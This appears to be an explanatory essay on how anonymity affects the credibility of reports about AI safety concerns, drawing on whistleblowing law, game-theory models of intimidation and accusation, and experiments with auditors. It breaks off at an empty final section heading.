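# Anonymity and credibility in reporting AI incidents and safety concerns

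## Anonymous, confidential and named reports

People who build AI systems are often the first to notice that something has gone wrong with one, or soon may. Companies, regulators and independent bodies run channels for reporting such problems, and they must decide how much to learn about the people who use them. Employees who fear for their jobs may stay silent unless nobody can trace the report to them. But a recipient who knows nothing about the author will find it harder to tell a sound report from a mistaken or invented one. Aviation, medicine and finance have dealt with this conflict for decades. AI adds a further difficulty because many of the reports concern dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

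Suppose an employee of an AI company is helping to test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. Eight people know about the test, which is meant to last two weeks. On the fourth day, with worrying results coming in, a manager stops the test, and the company releases the model on schedule. The employee thinks this was dangerous and wants to tell a government office that takes such reports.

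If the employee sends a *named* report, the office learns who wrote it and may pass the name on to the company. The office can confirm that the author works at the company, ask for the test plan, and hold the author responsible for lying. The employee is fully exposed to retaliation by the company.

In a *confidential* report, the office knows the employee's name and keeps it from everyone else. Its staff can still check and question the employee, who depends on their discretion, their computer security and the law. In the European appendix to its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for instance, OpenAI promises to share a reporting employee's identity only with authorised staff, "except where disclosure is required by law".

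An *anonymous* report is one whose author nobody else can identify, including the office that receives it. If an employee sends a letter with no name or return address, the office cannot reveal who sent it, but it also cannot ask for missing details, such as the date of a test. The employee may also need to prove later that they wrote the report. According to Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*, some organisations warn their staff that anonymous reporters may get less protection because no document links them to the disclosure.

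A *pseudonymous* report is an anonymous report whose author stays reachable under a made-up name or a number. Company hotlines commonly work this way. JD Supra's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* describes how the platform issues a PIN and a password, which the reporter uses to log back in and read the investigators' messages. OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, also has a reply channel, though the company simply calls the hotline anonymous.

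Everyday usage blurs these terms, especially in journalism. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Readers cannot identify them, but a journalist normally can. If the journalist knows who the sources are, they are confidential, and readers are trusting the journalist's judgement of them.

None of these arrangements protects an author if the report's content identifies them. If the employee's letter describes what happened on the fourth day, the company can narrow the search to eight people without the office's help. Those eight are the report's *anonymity set*, the people who could have written it. Dates, file names and quoted remarks make a report easier to check but also shrink that set.

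### Incidents and concerns

An *incident report* describes something that has happened, such as a harmful failure of an AI system or a near miss. A *concern report* warns about a risk or practice that may not yet have caused harm or broken a law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction, but its 2024 definition of an AI incident requires actual harm. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, it calls potential dangers "AI hazards", which would include near misses.

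The employee's report is a concern report. It combines a factual claim (the manager stopped the test on day four) with a judgement (releasing the model was therefore dangerous). Anyone with access to the company's logs could check the claim in an afternoon. The judgement is about probability, so a year without incidents after the release would not refute it.

OpenAI handles allegations of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. For misconduct, investigators gather documents, interview those involved and try to decide whether anyone broke a law or policy. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, calls such questions "high context", and warns that good-faith disagreement may remain at the end. Many safety concerns will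 therefore never be judged true or false, which makes it hard to measure the accuracy of a channel for reporting them.

Investigators also don't always have a law to measure the reported conduct against. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) imagines a company whose evaluators find that a model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model behind weak safeguards and misstates the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it "highly uncertain" whether this was illegal under American law at the time. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a similar case in which a company knowingly releases a model that can help someone make bioweapons. Without a clear rule to apply, as there is for fraud, an investigator of either case might first have to work out what a careful company would have done.

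Finally, the company holds the evidence. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former staff of AI companies, pointed out that these companies have substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, and only weak obligations to share it. Outsiders can inspect the track after a train derails, but when a manager stops a test, they can inspect nothing unless the company or an insider lets them. For example, some of Mills's sources thought the problem of controlling the newest models could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Both groups may be sincere and well placed, and an outside reader cannot tell which is right.

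### Three questions within "credibility"

Someone who calls a report credible is making three judgements at once. The first is about *position*, whether the author could know what the report claims. The second is about *sincerity*, whether the author believes it. The third is about *correctness*, whether the event happened or the risk is real. The employee might be well placed and sincere but still wrong if the manager had moved the remaining ten days of testing to another team.

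American courts have had to separate these judgements when police act on tips. In *Florida v. J.L.*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2000, an anonymous caller had told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found the young man, searched him and found the gun. The Court unanimously held that the tip had not justified the search. The caller was right, but the officers had no way of knowing that beforehand. Quoting an earlier case, the Court observed that an anonymous tip alone seldom demonstrates the informant's "basis of knowledge or veracity", meaning the informant's position and sincerity.

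The description was accurate, as Florida had argued, but anyone passing the bus stop could have given it. A letter that correctly gives a model's name and release date has the same weakness. In the earlier case, *Alabama v. White*, the caller had predicted a woman's movements before they happened. The Court accepted that tip, but only just, because a person may know someone's plans without knowing what is in their bag. The employee could make a similar prediction by describing the contents of the company's safety summary a week before it is published. That would be good evidence that the letter came from an insider, but much weaker evidence that the test ended early. These cases set the threshold for stopping and searching a person, and an office that only wants to send the company a few questions can reasonably act on less.

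Anonymity bears directly on position and sincerity. It can also keep a recipient from finding out whether the test ended early, though it has no effect on whether it did. The philosopher Goldberg (2013) argues in *Anonymous Assertions* that anonymous speakers lose credibility because hearers are entitled to expect less of speakers when few mechanisms hold those speakers to their responsibilities. If that is right, withholding a name from the public need not reduce credibility much, as long as somebody who knows the name can hold the author to account.

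A recipient can also check a reporter's position without asking for a name, though this reduces the reporter's privacy somewhat. AIWI, the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, runs an anonymous survey of staff at six leading AI companies. To keep outsiders out, it recruits through channels it can vouch for and asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It also looks for conflicting answers to catch people responding in bad faith. It promises "no metadata collection", but lists metadata on how people complete the survey among the things it monitors.

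### What anonymity costs and what it gives

CIRAS is a not-for-profit service for British transport and infrastructure workers that began on the railways in 1996. It accepts confidential reports but not anonymous ones. Its analysts talk to the worker, remove identifying details from the report, pass the concern to the company and relay the answer to the worker. They destroy the identifying details once the case closes. CIRAS justifies this policy with a five-point comparison, shown in the first two columns below. The last column adds what is possible with a reply channel that uses a PIN and password.

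| | Confidential report to CIRAS | Anonymous report, as CIRAS describes it | Anonymous report with a reply channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the author | CIRAS's analysts | No one | No one |
| Follow-up questions to the author | Yes, from the analysts | No | Yes, if the author logs back in |
| Author learns the company's response | Yes | No | Possible |
| Author can question the company | Yes, without being identified | No | Possible |
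| Author can comment on the outcome | Yes | No | Possible |

Four of the five rows, then, describe what is lost when communication is one-way, and software can restore most of it. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, and JD Supra describes how a quick answer from the reporter can make the difference between a thorough investigation and a file closed a month later. Two-way contact may also change how credible investigators find the reporter. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an online experiment in which investigators rated anonymous whistleblowers as less credible than identified ones after one-way messages, but not after an exchange.

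A reply channel is less useful for establishing the author's track record. A recipient who knows that an engineer's last three warnings were sound will read the fourth more carefully, but an anonymous author has no known history. A lasting pseudonym partly solves this problem. In *Florida v. J.L.*, Justice Kennedy imagined a caller with a recognisable voice who correctly reports crimes on two successive nights, and thought that police should not treat the third call like a stranger's. But most employees will see a safety test stopped early at most once in their career, so they will have no earlier reports to point to.

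Anonymity weakens sanctions for lying most of all. OpenAI withdraws its protection from anyone who knowingly raises a false concern, but that threat has little effect on an author it cannot identify. Kennedy wrote that an anonymous caller "can lie with impunity". A confidential channel preserves the threat because its staff know whom to hold responsible.

Despite these drawbacks, employees have good reason to want the protection anonymity offers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) collects 30 well-known cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered career harm. Only 13 per cent had reported anonymously, but the sample came from lists of famous whistleblowers, and people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. The figures show the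 danger of being identified, but not how much anonymity would have reduced it.

AI staff may have unusually large sums at stake. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at will, and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. In a survey by a commercial firm, Movchan Agency, 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 42 per cent gave fear of an industry blacklist as a reason and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. An agency's publicity survey is weak evidence for the exact percentages. The signatures on *A Right to Warn*, though few, are consistent with such fears. Four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at a frontier AI company, compared with one of the seven named signatories.

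Only a fifth of the people who went to CIRAS in 2021/22 without first trying their employer's own channels did so because they feared retribution. The rest had other reasons, which hiding their names from the employer would not by itself have addressed.

### Four kinds of bad report

Worries about anonymous channels tend to lump together several problems that need different remedies.

A reporter can make an *honest error*, for example by not knowing that another team had taken over a test. Questions and expert review can correct such errors. Punishment would mainly deter careful people who are unsure of their facts. The European Union's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), therefore protects people who raise reasonable suspicions without proof, though not those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours.

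A colleague acts out of *malice* if they report that a test ended early, knowing that it didn't, to get the manager fired. Penalties can deter this if someone knows the author's name. If nobody does, the recipient has to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the author, such as the test logs, and hear the manager's side before acting.

A *strategic report* is one that its author files to gain something or hurt someone, whether or not it is true. Examples include the malicious colleague's invention and an accurate report from an employee who expects dismissal and hopes that whistleblower status will prevent it. In the commentary *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the letter's signatories, describes an employee who fills a whistleblowing form with trade secrets unrelated to any danger, hoping that they will leak. Screening out selfish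 motives would be a poor defence, because the same person can have selfish and moral motives. Beri and Baker found apparent moral reasons in at least 87 per cent of their cases and financial ones in 27 per cent, so some people must have had both. Under the European directive, a reporter's motive does not affect their protection. A recipient does better to judge the report's content and remove what its author stands to gain, in Saunders's example by keeping trade secrets within the office.

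A *flood* of reports, meaning more than the recipient can examine carefully, can make a channel ineffective even if every author is honest. Suppose the office can examine 20 reports a month carefully and receives 200. The employee's letter then has a one in ten chance of a careful reading, even if it is true. Possible remedies are adding staff, improving sorting or making reports slightly harder to file. Beri and Baker treat attracting tips and processing them as separate problems, and a promise of anonymity helps with the first but may worsen the second. Floods and lies also need different remedies, because threatening punishment would not shorten a queue of honest reports and extra staff alone would not expose a skilful liar.

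## What theory says can be inferred from unverifiable reports

A recipient who cannot check any single report can still estimate what share of the reports are true. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the allegation is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the allegation unchanged. A ratio of 10 turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 10 to 9, slightly better than even.

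Suppose a channel receives 10 true and 40 false reports a month, and its staff have time to examine 25, picked at random. The channel's precision, the share of received reports that are true, is 20 per cent, and the staff find on average 5 true reports a month. If a flood adds 450 false reports a month, precision falls to 2 per cent and the staff find on average one true report every two months.

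The staff could respond by examining only reports that pass a quick test, such as whether they name a real internal document. If 9 of the true reports and 8 of the false ones pass, the staff can then examine all 17, and more than half of them are true.

| | True reports | False reports | Precision | Reports examined | True reports found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 10 | 40 | 20% | 25 | 5 |
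| Flood | 10 | 490 | 2% | 25 | 0.5 |
| Flood, after the test | 9 | 8 | 53% | 17 | 9 |

Passing the test moves a report's odds of being true from 1:49 to 9:8, a likelihood ratio of about 55. This result depends heavily on how many false reports pass. If a tenth of them did, the staff would face 9 true and 49 false reports and would find about 4 of the true ones. The test also loses one true report, probably not at random, because an employee who leaves out document names to stay anonymous will fail a test like this.

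The likelihood ratio, which the example treats as fixed, depends on who decides to report. People decide partly by guessing what the recipient, the accused and other witnesses will do. Economists study such decisions as games.

### How a threat silences a witness

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analysed a game with three players. They call them the principal, the agent and the monitor. In the example of the stopped test, these would be the government office, the manager and an employee who saw what the manager did. The game runs as follows:

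1. The office commits to two rates: how often it will intervene after a complaint, and how often it will intervene without one.
2. The manager, knowing both rates, decides whether to misbehave and tells the employee what retaliation will follow if the office intervenes.
3. The employee sees what the manager did and decides whether to complain.
4. The office intervenes, or doesn't, at the rates it announced.
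5. The manager sees whether the office intervened, but never sees the complaint, and retaliates as threatened.

If the office intervenes only after complaints, an intervention proves that somebody complained. If only one person knew about the misconduct, the manager can tell who reported it, however well the hotline protects its callers. In a November 2014 revision of their paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel give the example of two police officers on patrol, where only one can have reported the other. They think this may explain why stronger promises of anonymity had little effect in the experiments they cite.

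The manager can also make the threat very severe without ever having to carry it out. The employee believes the threat and stays silent, so the office never intervenes.

Intervening now and then without a complaint lets an employee who did complain plausibly deny it. It also means the manager must sometimes carry out the threatened retaliation against an employee who kept quiet, which is bad for the manager if it means losing a good engineer or risking a lawsuit.

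Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with the example of a manager who gains 5 from misbehaving and loses 10 if the office then intervenes. With the other payoffs they chose, the office does best to intervene after 50 per cent of complaints and about 5 per cent of the time when there is no complaint. A manager who misbehaves and lets the employee complain has a 50 per cent chance of losing 10, which cancels the gain of 5. To silence the employee, the manager needs a threat that he would lose about 87 by carrying out. He then has a 5 per cent chance of losing both the 87 and the 10, which also cancels the gain, so he may as well behave. If the office intervened without a complaint only 1 per cent of the time, a manager who silenced the employee would lose only about 1 on average and would gain by misbehaving.

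The manager also uses Bayes' rule. At rates of 50 and 5 per cent, an intervention is about ten times as likely if the employee complained as if they didn't. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this ratio the information content of intervention. If it is too high, the manager's threats stop employees from complaining. An office that wants to hear from witnesses must therefore *garble* its response by adding enough randomness that an intervention is only weak evidence of a complaint.

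The best policy in the example also ignores half of all complaints. This keeps the ratio down without adding unprompted interventions, which burden honest managers. But the office could act on every complaint and still deter this manager by slightly raising the rate at which it intervenes without a complaint, from 5.2 to about 5.4 per cent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that a government that ignores complaints looks as if it is protecting wrongdoers, and suggest it may prefer to act on all of them.

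An office may also find it hard to convince people that it acts at random. One proposal is to build the chance into the recording of answers. In the version now known as hard garbling, software asks every employee whether they want to complain, records every "yes" as "yes", and changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes". The office then acts on every recorded "yes". Suppose the share is one in ten and 28 of 100 answers are recorded as "yes". The office can work out that about 20 people complained and that the software changed about 8 of the other 80 answers. Neither the office nor anyone who steals its records can tell who those 20 people are. Older survey methods ask respondents to randomise their own answers, but an intimidated employee can ignore that instruction and answer "no". Researchers have since tried hard garbling in a survey in Bangladesh.

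Some evidence from Britain suggests that unprompted investigations encourage complaints. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of listed companies, investigated only when it received a credible complaint. It then began to examine between 180 and 270 companies a year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel attribute the rise to deniability, because a company's own auditor could now report it without an investigation revealing that they had. They offer this only as an anecdote, since European accounting standards were changing in the same period. Muço (2019) suggests in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that audits may also encourage whistleblowers by making it more likely that someone will listen. The British figures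 cannot separate that effect from the effect of deniability.

### What a complaint rate reveals

An office that receives no complaints can't tell whether nothing is wrong or threats have silenced the witnesses. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove more generally that if the office keeps to one rate of intervention when there is a complaint and another when there isn't, any level of complaints is consistent with any level of wrongdoing. Complaints from 10 per cent of teams could mean that every manager misbehaves and most witnesses are too frightened or indifferent to say so, or that every manager is honest and a tenth of the witnesses are malicious.

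An office can learn more by changing its rates. Suppose it raises them from 20 and 2 per cent to 40 and 4 per cent, keeping the ratio at ten to one, and complaints fall from 25 to 10 in every 100 teams. At least 15 of the 100 managers must then have stopped misbehaving. When the ratio stays the same, a witness's decision to complain changes only if the manager's conduct changes, and raising both rates together can only discourage misconduct. By the same reasoning, a rise from 10 to 25 complaints would, oddly, also mean that at least 15 managers had reformed.

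This leads to a rule of thumb for setting enforcement. The office first intervenes without a complaint often enough that witnesses start complaining. It then raises its rates of intervention with and without a complaint in proportion until complaints fall to an acceptable level.

Keeping the ratio fixed is essential. Chassang and Padró i Miquel construct a case in which the office intervenes more often but also lets the ratio change. Complaints fall from 70 to 30 per cent, which looks like success, but wrongdoing rises from zero to 30 per cent. Interventions without a complaint hurt honest managers, so managers have less reason to be honest. Many of the original complaints also came from malicious witnesses. Deniability protects a colleague who wants to get an honest manager investigated as well as a frightened employee, so an office that garbles its response still needs an easy way to clear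 the innocent.

### The price of speaking

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) describes how retaliation silences some witnesses but can also make those who do speak more believable.

They assume that a person deciding whether to accuse someone wants to see a real offender punished, fears retaliation if the accusation fails, and may like or dislike the accused. Someone who saw an offence therefore has one more reason to speak than someone who didn't. The table below applies their formula to an accusation with an even chance of success. The harm from retaliation is measured relative to the satisfaction of seeing a real offender punished, which is set to 1. Feelings about the accused follow a bell curve centred on indifference, so half of those who saw nothing would still welcome a conviction.

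| Cost of retaliation if the accusation fails | Accuse after seeing an offence | Accuse after seeing nothing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 |

In the table's most dangerous case, an accusation carries ten times as much weight as it does when speaking is safe, but about 98 per cent of real witnesses say nothing. Anonymity that actually removed the danger of retaliation would move a channel from the bottom of the table towards the top. The channel would receive far more true reports, but each report would deserve less trust.

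The exact figures depend on the assumed bell curve, and a workforce with fewer grudges would give better ratios in every row. The tendency itself depends on extreme grudges being very rare. If a few people would accept almost any harm to themselves to hurt the accused, making reporting riskier mostly deters honest people. The table also covers only what readers can infer from the fact that someone made an accusation. An office that can question the author or check documents has other evidence, so it can make reporting safe and still judge the accusation.

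### Several accusers

Pei and Strulovici show that two accusations may be no more convincing than one when the accused plans around the rule for punishment.

In one model, an employer could wrong either of two employees, or both. Each employee sees only what happens to them. A judge considers all the evidence together and convicts if the chance that the employer committed *at least one* offence is high enough. The punishment is severe compared with what the employer gains from an offence.

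Under these conditions, the only stable outcome is one in which conviction requires accusations from both employees, and the employer, knowing this, wrongs at most one of them. If a single accusation were sometimes enough, two would always be enough, and the risk would deter the employer from ever offending. But a judge who knew that the employer never offended would have no reason to believe any accusation.

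The employees can work this out too. An employee who suffered the offence realises that the other probably has nothing to report, so an accusation would probably stand alone, fail and lead to retaliation. An employee who saw nothing but has a grudge realises that the colleague may well be a victim and may well speak up, so joining in is fairly safe. Victims therefore become more cautious and people with grudges become bolder, until both accuse at nearly the same rate. As the punishment grows, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and offending becomes so common that the probability of an offence nearly meets the judge's standard before anyone speaks. If the judge requires 90 per cent certainty, that probability approaches 90 per cent, unless fewer than 90 per cent of employers would ever want to offend.

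As the number of witnesses grows, each becomes more likely to accuse, but their accusations together reveal less because a growing share are false.

Pei and Strulovici's main remedy is to judge each accusation separately. The judge asks whether the employer wronged this particular employee, without adding the accusations together. Employees then no longer need each other's support, the employer gains nothing by spacing out offences, and accusations become informative again. But the results can look absurd. Suppose the judge requires more than 50 per cent certainty. The judge would acquit a defendant who almost certainly committed one of two offences, with a 49.5 per cent chance for each, but convict a defendant with a 51 per cent chance of having committed a single offence. Few boards or regulators could hold to such a rule under public pressure.

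Milder punishment is another option. If the penalty is moderate, one accusation can sometimes be enough to bring punishment, and an employer who offends may as well wrong both employees. Each victim can then expect that the other employee was wronged too, which makes speaking safer. Fewer employers offend, but those who do commit more offences, and setting the penalty correctly requires knowing how much the employer gains from offending. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), an earlier version of the work, also considers rewarding an employee who accuses alone. This works in the model, but it costs money and gives the employer and employees an incentive to collude. The paper also suggests limiting how many subordinates one person has power over.

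Several proposed remedies do little in this model. Punishing people whose accusations later prove false has the same effect as strengthening witnesses' wish to see real offenders convicted, which helps when there is one witness but doesn't solve the problem with several. Lowering the standard of proof deters more offences but convicts more innocent people. At a 10 per cent standard, 90 per cent of those convicted would be innocent. Keeping accusations secret until two match, as escrow services do, reduces retaliation but also makes lying safer.

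An office that handles reports about companies has to choose between adding reports up and judging each one separately. Five weak reports about five different teams at a company may convince its staff that something is wrong there. If the office penalizes the company because of that impression, it is adding the reports up. It can avoid this by using the total only to decide where to investigate, and basing any penalty on a specific event it has established.

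### Accusers who wait for each other

In Pei and Strulovici's model, all employees decide at the same moment whether to report, but real accusers often wait to see whether anyone else comes forward. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2018) studies this waiting with sexual misconduct in mind, where the same person often harms several people and there is little physical evidence.

In their model, a guilty person may harm a victim in each of two periods. An innocent person may instead acquire a libeller, someone with a grudge who is willing to lie. Victims and libellers gain equally from an arrest and face the same range of losses for speaking, so a reader cannot tell them apart by what they stand to gain or lose. The authorities act only if there are two accusations. The only difference between victims and libellers is that a victim assigns a higher probability to there being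 another victim than a libeller does to there being another libeller.

This difference is enough to make accusations informative. The first person to speak risks that nobody will follow, and that risk is lower for victims than for libellers. Lee and Suen give an example with a 30 per cent chance of a victim in each period if the accused is guilty, and a 10 per cent chance of a libeller if not. If nobody else has spoken, about 22 per cent of victims speak immediately, compared with 8 per cent of libellers. If everyone always spoke immediately, two accusations would be 9 times as likely against a guilty person as against an innocent one. Because victims are more willing to go first, two prompt accusations are a little over 24 times as likely. If one person in fifty were guilty, two prompt accusations would raise the probability of guilt from 2 per cent to about a third, compared with 16 per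 cent if everyone always spoke immediately.

When the second accusation comes from someone who held back earlier, the ratio drops to about 20, because libellers are more likely to wait for someone else to accuse first. Some suspicion of late accusers is therefore rational in this model, but the effect is small. Two accusations, one of them late, are still far more convincing than they would be if timing carried no information. Most victims in the example also keep quiet at first, so a delay is no sign that an individual accuser is lying.

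The advantage reverses if one accusation is enough for an arrest. Everyone would then prefer that somebody else take on the burden of speaking. Victims are more confident than libellers that there is another victim, so they wait more often.

The encouragement also weakens when potential accusers cannot see that someone has already spoken. An office that keeps every report secret protects the first reporter from exposure, but a second witness who was waiting for someone else to come forward will never learn that someone has. The office could announce that it has received a report about a company without describing the report. That would encourage real witnesses, but it would also alert the company and prompt opportunists to make false reports.

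### How well the models fit AI companies

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's central assumption, that few people know about the misconduct, describes AI companies well. Only eight people knew about the stopped test. Chassang and Padró i Miquel extend their game to several witnesses of the same conduct and find that a manager can still silence all of them by threatening the whole group, if the office never intervenes without a complaint. But the manager would lose a lot by carrying out that threat against eight researchers who are hard to replace, so a modest rate of unprompted checks might be enough to deter it.

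Strong retaliation is also a reasonable assumption, given how much staff may lose in equity and future jobs. The main version of the game leaves out payments for silence because a successful threat costs nothing, while a bribe has to be paid every time. Equity blurs this distinction, since a company grants it anyway to attract staff and can make employees fear losing it if they speak. Ortner and Chassang study the case in which a wrongdoer can bribe the person investigating them. Their remedy is again to randomize, secretly varying the investigator's rewards so that the wrongdoer doesn't know how large a bribe would be needed.

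Pei and Strulovici's model is a worse match for the stopped test. Their perverse result requires separate offences with separate witnesses, so that a witness to one offence has reason to think another is less likely. The eight testers all saw the same event, so each can expect the others to confirm it. The model would be more relevant to a company that took one shortcut in each of several teams and kept the teams from telling each other what they had seen.

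All three models assume that witnesses know whether an offence took place, so every false accusation is deliberate. But many AI concerns are judgements about risk, which a sincere and well-placed engineer can get wrong. This matters most for Lee and Suen's argument, which depends on true accusers expecting more corroboration than false ones. Malicious colleagues may be rare and isolated, but people who misread the same test result will often agree. Reports from five engineers who relied on one flawed chart are no better evidence than a report from one of them, so an office that treats the five as independent witnesses will be badly misled.

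The models also rest on the assumption that the principal can impose a large enough loss on the wrongdoer. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example, the rate of intervention after a complaint is the manager's gain from misbehaving divided by the loss from an intervention, which is 5 divided by 10, or 50 per cent. If the loss were only 4, the office would have to intervene after 125 per cent of complaints, which is impossible. An office that can only send questions has the same problem when early release is worth a great deal to the company. Where no law defines the misconduct, the office may be unable to impose any loss.

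Measuring wrongdoing by varying the intervention rates is harder still. It requires many comparable pairs of managers and witnesses, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies. A regulator could treat teams or model releases as its units, but a 5 per cent rate of unprompted checks would mean one check in every twenty releases. Companies and employees could wait years for evidence that the office was keeping its promise.

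Checks that aren't prompted by a report could require few resources, at least for factual claims. An office with the legal power to demand records could request the test logs of releases chosen by public lottery, as well as those that had drawn complaints. The employee's report that the test stopped on day four would then prompt a request the company might have received anyway.

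## Experiments on who reports and who is believed

Economic models make assumptions about how witnesses and readers behave, and experiments can test some of them. Researchers have studied readers mainly by asking auditors to rate invented reports. They have studied reporters in games played by students and in a large survey of Bangladeshi garment workers.

### How auditors rate unsigned reports

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to give employees an anonymous channel for complaints about accounting, and internal auditors often handle these complaints. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, gave 79 heads of internal audit and their deputies an invented report of false accounting. Some participants read that the source was anonymous, and others read that it was not. The report also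 varied in whether the wrongdoers had got around the company's financial controls or exploited serious weaknesses in them, which would embarrass the auditors who checked those controls.

Participants found the anonymous report significantly less credible. They also found the embarrassing version less credible, but set aside more resources to investigate it. Guthrie's *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (2008), an earlier account of the research, covers 94 participants and has the same credibility findings. In that account, though, neither anonymity nor embarrassment significantly affected the resources set aside. Participants' comments suggested that they had deliberately put their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully.

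A similar experiment seemed to give a more worrying result. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, Hunton and Rose (2011) reported that 83 audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, found anonymous allegations less credible than signed ones and allocated less money to investigating them. The magazine strategy+business gave the averages as about $24,000 for an anonymous complaint and $40,000 for a signed one.

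The journal retracted that paper in 2015. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) reports that Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. He had also generated the data for this one, and he supplied nothing to support them when asked. Rose, his co-author, requested the retraction. Nobody has shown that these data were fabricated, but they can't be verified, so the $16,000 difference should not count as evidence. The economics catalogue EconPapers still listed the abstract in March 2025 without mentioning the retraction.

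Guthrie adapted her case from Hunton and Rose's, and Rose co-wrote the 2012 article. The retraction does not undermine the article's main result, because Hunton was not an author and the participants were different. However, it does undermine Guthrie's suggestion that internal auditors pursue anonymous reports more diligently than directors do, because the evidence about directors came from the retracted experiment.

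### What a reply changes

*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, whose lead author was Jacob Young, found no statistically detectable credibility gap after an exchange of messages. Young's doctoral thesis, *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (2015), appears to describe the same experiment, or an earlier version of it, in enough detail to judge how much the result can support.

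The 301 participants came from professional bodies for compliance officers, fraud examiners, accountants and internal auditors. Each read about a fictional glass-coating company, then a transcript of messages between an investigator and an employee. The employee alleged that the chief executive wanted to backdate invoices and shipping papers so that about $2 million of sales would count towards the previous year. The transcripts varied in whether they named the employee, how much the first message revealed, and whether the employee answered when the investigator asked for more information.

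Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100. They also decided how much of a $100,000 budget to spend investigating it, knowing that a new compliance programme needed the rest. The average credibility ratings were as follows.

| What the employee sent | Anonymous | Identified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, then silence | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
| Half the details, then silence | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.9 |
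| Full report, then a reply adding nothing | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Half the details, then a reply adding nothing | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Half the details, then the other half on request | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |

Across all five rows, anonymous reports scored 6.5 points lower on average, a modest gap of about 0.4 standard deviations of the ratings. The average gap was 10.7 points in the two rows where the employee did not reply. In the three rows where the employee replied, it was 3.7 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

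The data are compatible with a substantial credibility gap between anonymous and named authors even when there is a reply channel. Each row compares about 30 people with about 30 others, and individual ratings varied widely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap after a reply, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about −1 point, a slight advantage for anonymous authors, to about 8 points, a bigger penalty than the average for the whole experiment. The improvement from one-way to two-way messages, about 7 points, is also uncertain, with an interval from just below zero to about 15.

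Young compared anonymous authors who supplied the missing details with identified authors who sent a single message. The anonymous authors scored 5.6 points lower. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time if there were no true gap, so Young concluded that investigators can see the two as equally credible. But the test had too few participants to distinguish a gap of that size from no gap, and 5.6 points is nearly as large as the 6.5-point gap that Young treats as real in the thesis.

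To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers have to decide how large a gap would matter, then show that all plausible values of the true gap are smaller. If a gap of 5 points would matter and ratings were as scattered as Young's, an experiment would need about 180 people in each group to have a good chance of ruling that gap out, even if the true gap were zero.

The result for budgets is firmer. Participants allocated about $60,400 to anonymous reports and $60,900 to identified ones, and the data are hard to reconcile with a true difference of more than about $7,000 either way. There is no gap like the one in the retracted study. Young suggests that participants may have thought the allegation serious enough to investigate regardless of who made it, or may have expected an anonymous report to cost more to check, which would offset any tendency to spend less on it.

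In the table, anonymous authors who replied only to say they had nothing to add scored about 6 points higher than those who did not reply. Young did not test this comparison separately, so it needs repeating. If the difference holds up, readers were responding to the reply itself, since it contained no new evidence. Because a forger can also reply, investigators would do better to ask something that only a real insider could easily answer. Young's participants could not ask questions because they read finished transcripts.

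These experiments cannot show whether doubting anonymous reports is a mistake, because the allegations were fictional and participants could not be right or wrong about them. If anonymous reports are in practice a little less reliable than signed ones, rating their credibility a few points lower would be sensible.

### Hard garbling in a garment factory

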